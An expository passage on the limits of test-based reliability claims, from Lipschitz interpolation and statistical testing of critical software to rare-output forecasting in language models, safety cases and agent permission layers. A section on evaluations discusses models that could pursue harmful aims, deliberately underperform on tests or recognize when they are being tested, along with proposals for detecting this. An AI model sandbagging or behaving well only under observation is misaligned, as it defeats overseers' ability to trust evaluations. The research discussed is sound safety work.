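Suppose a network has passed 3,000 tests, each with a margin of at least 0.2, and L is provably at most 4 when distance means the largest change in any one input. Each test then covers every point within 0.2/4 = 0.05 of it, a box with sides of 0.1. If each input runs from 0 to 1, ten boxes fit along it.

| Number of inputs | Tests needed | Are 3,000 enough? |
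|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 10,000 | No |

For three inputs, the tests have to be placed so that their boxes cover the whole range. If the tester chose all 3,000 at random, about 5% of the range would remain uncovered, because a typical point would have a (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ chance of lying outside every box.

For four inputs, 3,000 boxes cover at most 30% of the range. The finest even grid possible with 3,000 tests has seven values per input, or 2,401 tests, and leaves some points 0.071 from the nearest test. The output at those points could be 0.29 higher than at the nearest test. The claim would hold if every margin were at least 0.29, or if L were at most 2.8.

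Proving L matters as much as the number of tests. On Jordan and Dimakis's digit networks, the largest sampled slope was on average 42% below the true constant. If the value of 4 for L were a sampled estimate with the same error, the true constant would be 6.9, and a network with three inputs would need 5,832 tests instead of 1,000.

The 3,000 passes support a statistical claim instead if the tester drew the inputs independently from the operational profile. A system with failure rate p passes them all with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This bound doesn't depend on how many possible inputs there are or whether the output jumps between them.

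But if the system processes ten images a second, a failure rate of 0.1% means a failure every 100 seconds on average. The limit also does not apply to a particular input or a changed profile. Suppose a car's vision system fails on every image with falling snow, and such images make up 0.05% of the profile. The system has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. In a city where 10% of images show falling snow, it would fail on that 10%.

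### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

To show that a failure rate is ten times lower, a tester needs about ten times as many passes. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what this means for the most critical systems. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer began with no opinion about its reliability. The probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

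After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. An observer could expect an even chance of another 10⁹ hours without failure only after watching the system run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets the target of one failure per 10⁹ hours still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

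Evidence other than test results gives limited help. Littlewood and Strigini show that after only 1,000 hours of testing without failure, an observer can give a system an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they essentially believed this before testing began. A good record with earlier products also adds little. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after ten successes there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short.

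Running many copies at once doesn't solve the problem either. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

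Testers could instead remove each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs, assuming the failure rate would keep falling along the same trend. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Progress slows because testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, increasing the testing almost twelvefold increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

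A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failure. The problem is at least as serious for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one mistake can change its output on any other input.

Statistical testing can demonstrate very low failure rates for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target failure rate would take only 16 days. They consider this irrelevant to flight control, which handles about ten inputs a second.

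### Combining local robustness with the operational profile

A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for small changes to that input. Zhao and colleagues (2020) treat local robustness as useful evidence but not enough to justify a claim about a whole system, because it covers only the neighbourhoods someone has checked. They use it to justify an initial belief about the failure rate, then update that belief with results from the system's use.

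For example, suppose proofs and good development records justify 90% confidence that a system never fails, and the system then passes 3,000 tests. The assessor assumes the worst about the failure rate in the other 10% of cases. A high rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a very low one would cause few failures, so the worst possibility is a rate close to one in 3,000. The expected failure rate is then at most about one in 76,000. This calculation assumes independent tests, an unchanging system and a constant operational profile. It also depends on justifying the 90%, and Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a perfect learned model is likely for any real application, because failures are so easy to find.

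Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine local robustness with the operational profile more directly. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

failure rate = Σᵢ (chance that an input falls in cell i) × (chance that the network is wrong there).

Their main example is a network that sorts points in a square into two classes. The closest points from different classes are 0.004013 apart, so they divide the square into a 250 × 250 grid of cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that each cell has a single correct answer. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the positions of the collected data. They run the network on random inputs in a cell to find out how often it is wrong there.

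A photograph has too many dimensions for this, so they use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. It reduces each MNIST digit to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph to 16. They then divide the compressed space into cells and check only the most probable 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. Checking the CIFAR-10 cells takes about 43 hours of computation, at 6.74 seconds per cell.

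| Data | Error on test set | Average error across cells | Error weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

In the square, weighting raises the average because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. For MNIST, weighting lowers the average because the network makes fewer mistakes in the common cells. Both image networks do worse across the cells than on their test sets because the method also tests them on altered versions of the images.

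The statistical confidence may be overstated. For the square, the published 97.5% upper bound is 0.49%, almost identical to the estimate. The formula gives this result only if the figure listed as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.9%.

The most questionable assumption is that the network's most common answer is correct in cells that contain no labelled data. Zhao and colleagues find this answer by running the network on several inputs in each such cell. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no failures there. It would therefore miss a solid region of failures like the ones Bishop found in reactor software, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such regions would require a different method. The assumption may also help explain why the estimate for the square is so far below the test error, although both should measure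 failures under the same profile. Zhao and colleagues interpret the low average across cells as a sign that the network is robust.

The method also assumes that the collected data represent real use, that the distance between classes in the data holds for all inputs, that the cell estimates are independent, and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. The last assumption is doubtful for images. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the neighbourhood of an MNIST image includes every image whose pixels each differ from the original by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these images have heavy random noise that an ordinary scanner would rarely produce.

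Dong and colleagues check a random sample of neighbourhoods instead of the most probable cells, which adds the assumption that sampling is the main source of error. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated failure rate. On the ground vehicle, which had to recognize traffic signs, the same training reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

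They also connect the classifier's errors to physical harm. For example, a misclassified object can lead the underwater vehicle to plan a bad route and come too close to an oil pipeline. A fault tree diagram combines the probabilities along such chains of events, so engineers can work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to the error rate the classifier must meet. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable rate on the record of human divers, but little data on it exists.

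### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model that answers billions of prompts will receive many that no test set contains. Researchers have tried to estimate the frequency of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often transformers with one, two or four layers would produce a particular next token on each of eight artificial prompt distributions. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model on 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so simple random sampling would nearly always have found no case of the token.

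Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which tries prompts likely to produce the target token more often than they normally occur, then gives them less weight to correct for this. If a prompt comes up 1,000 times as often as it normally would, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores. The better version of it splits each internal vector into two parts, treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

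Importance sampling fails if the search never finds a prompt that produces the token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that it often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because the two parts are not really independent. Overestimates are safer when missing a failure would do great harm, so a tester might choose recombination even though it is less accurate. All these experiments used small models and a single output token, whereas a harmful plan may be thousands of tokens long.

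In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability p in full-sized models. This is the chance that a response to the prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has a small but nonzero p, so a test set with no failures still contains information. They convert p to the score −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

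Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability p of causing a failure of at least e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The exponent is half as large for prompts that are ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a p of at least e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, and one in 100,000 has a p of at least e⁻¹·²⁵, or 29%. A developer whose 1,000 test prompts almost never caused a failure would therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that often causes a failure.

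Jones and colleagues forecast, among other things, whether models would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. With 900 test prompts and a simulated deployment of 90,000 prompts, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the worst prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires sampling many responses to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of responses needed by using importance sampling.

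The forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in use, and that the line stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Forecasts can also be badly wrong if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in use will include about 100. The test scores may carry no information about these dangerous prompts.

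Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model instead of changing the forecast. They train the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line, and block changes that would achieve this by making it riskier. The forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was only about threefold.

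Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare behaviour without seeing a model's internal values or probabilities. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, search near them for prompts with more extreme responses, and repeat. If one prompt in ten reaches each new level, six levels correspond to a probability of one in a million. They used this method to measure excessively long responses in twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 prompts. But a formula generates the prompts by picking tokens according to another model's vectors. The results are therefore useful for comparing models under the same conditions but, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge, don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in use.

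### From evaluations to safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that safety cases for advanced AI often depend on two premises. One is that a model probably can't cause harm through a capability it didn't show in tests. The other is that weaker warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability does.

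They reject the first premise because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. On a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded with 5% of one type of flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it succeeded with 71% on the first attempt and 100% after several attempts.

This is consistent with the statistical argument, which applies to a fixed system and a fixed operational profile. The better tools created a different system, so the earlier failures put no limit on its success rate. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of questions will probably do about as well on others from the same set, but they object that real tasks don't come from that set.

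The premise about warning signs involves interpolating between models instead of between inputs. Barnett and Thiergart report that early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly relied on a "safety buffer". Developers who find no warning signs in one model assume that somewhat more capable models are also safe until the next test. This works only if dangerous capabilities grow slowly enough between tests, which is the same kind of assumption as a bound on steepness. Nobody has a certified bound of that kind, and in the security example the success rate jumped without any change to the model.

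Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about using evaluations to rule out misuse than to rule out harm from a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. To rule out misuse, evaluators need to be better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, which is possible in principle if they have tools and access that attackers lack. A model with harmful aims might use abilities that the evaluators never found, or deliberately do badly on tests. Developers can give it apparent opportunities to cause harm unobserved, but good behaviour there is weak evidence if the model can recognize a test.

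Wu and Hilton suggest a way to detect a model that behaves well only in tests. A tester could define a prompt distribution so broad that it gives some probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under it. For such a model, that probability would be above zero even if no sampled prompt revealed the problem. Existing methods are far from being able to make this estimate for a large model.

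Testing on realistic conversations partly answers the objection that test questions don't resemble real tasks. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model would misbehave in conversations like those it has in use. Like any direct sampling, it is less precise when the behaviour is very rare. If a developer simulates a million independent conversations and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about three in a million. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 3,000 failures a day.

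### Controllers, image classifiers and agents

The table shows how the conditions for an interpolation claim apply to a controller with a few measured inputs, a photo classifier, and a language model agent.

| Condition | Small controller | Image classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance that tracks the harm | Usually available, in physical units | Only for small changes to an image | No reliable measure |
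| Certified bound on change | Practical over the whole range | Practical near single images | None useful for an ordinary transformer |
| Margin at each test | Distance from a physical limit, or gap between scores | Gap between the two highest scores | Available for each token but not for the outcome of a task |
| Tests close to every input | Practical for about three or four inputs | No | No |
| Detection of inputs outside the range | Compare each input with its limits | Possible but unreliable | No clear boundary to check |

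A small controller can meet all five conditions for a claim about single outputs. For a controller with five or six inputs, a verification program is usually a better choice than a grid of tests, as it was for the collision-avoidance networks. A claim about a whole flight also needs a model of how the aircraft moves.

A tester can use interpolation to support a claim about how an image classifier handles small changes to a particular photograph. A claim about new photographs has to be statistical, and it requires test images that match those the classifier receives in use. Zhao and colleagues' method adds information about the neighbourhoods of likely images, but its estimate still depends on knowing the correct answers and the operational profile, which is how often each kind of image occurs in use.

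A language-model agent meets none of the conditions at the level of whole tasks, so the evidence from testing it is statistical. Actions within a task depend on one another, so the tester should count tasks instead of actions. If an agent completes 1,000 independent tasks without a failure and takes 100 actions in each, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.3% per task. Treating the 100,000 actions as independent tests would give a misleading limit of 0.003% per action.

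The operational profile is also less stable for an agent than for a controller. Users give an agent new kinds of work as it improves, and attackers look for inputs that make it fail. An attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly, so a failure that was one in a million can become common.

Developers can make a stronger safety claim when conventional software limits what the agent can do. Suppose every file operation passes through a short program that permits reading and copying but refuses deletion. Engineers can prove that the program never forwards a delete command. If the agent has no other access to the files, it can't delete them, however the model behaves between test prompts. The proof covers only harms that the engineers can define as forbidden operations. The agent could still copy a confidential file into a public folder, unless the program also checked where each copy was going.
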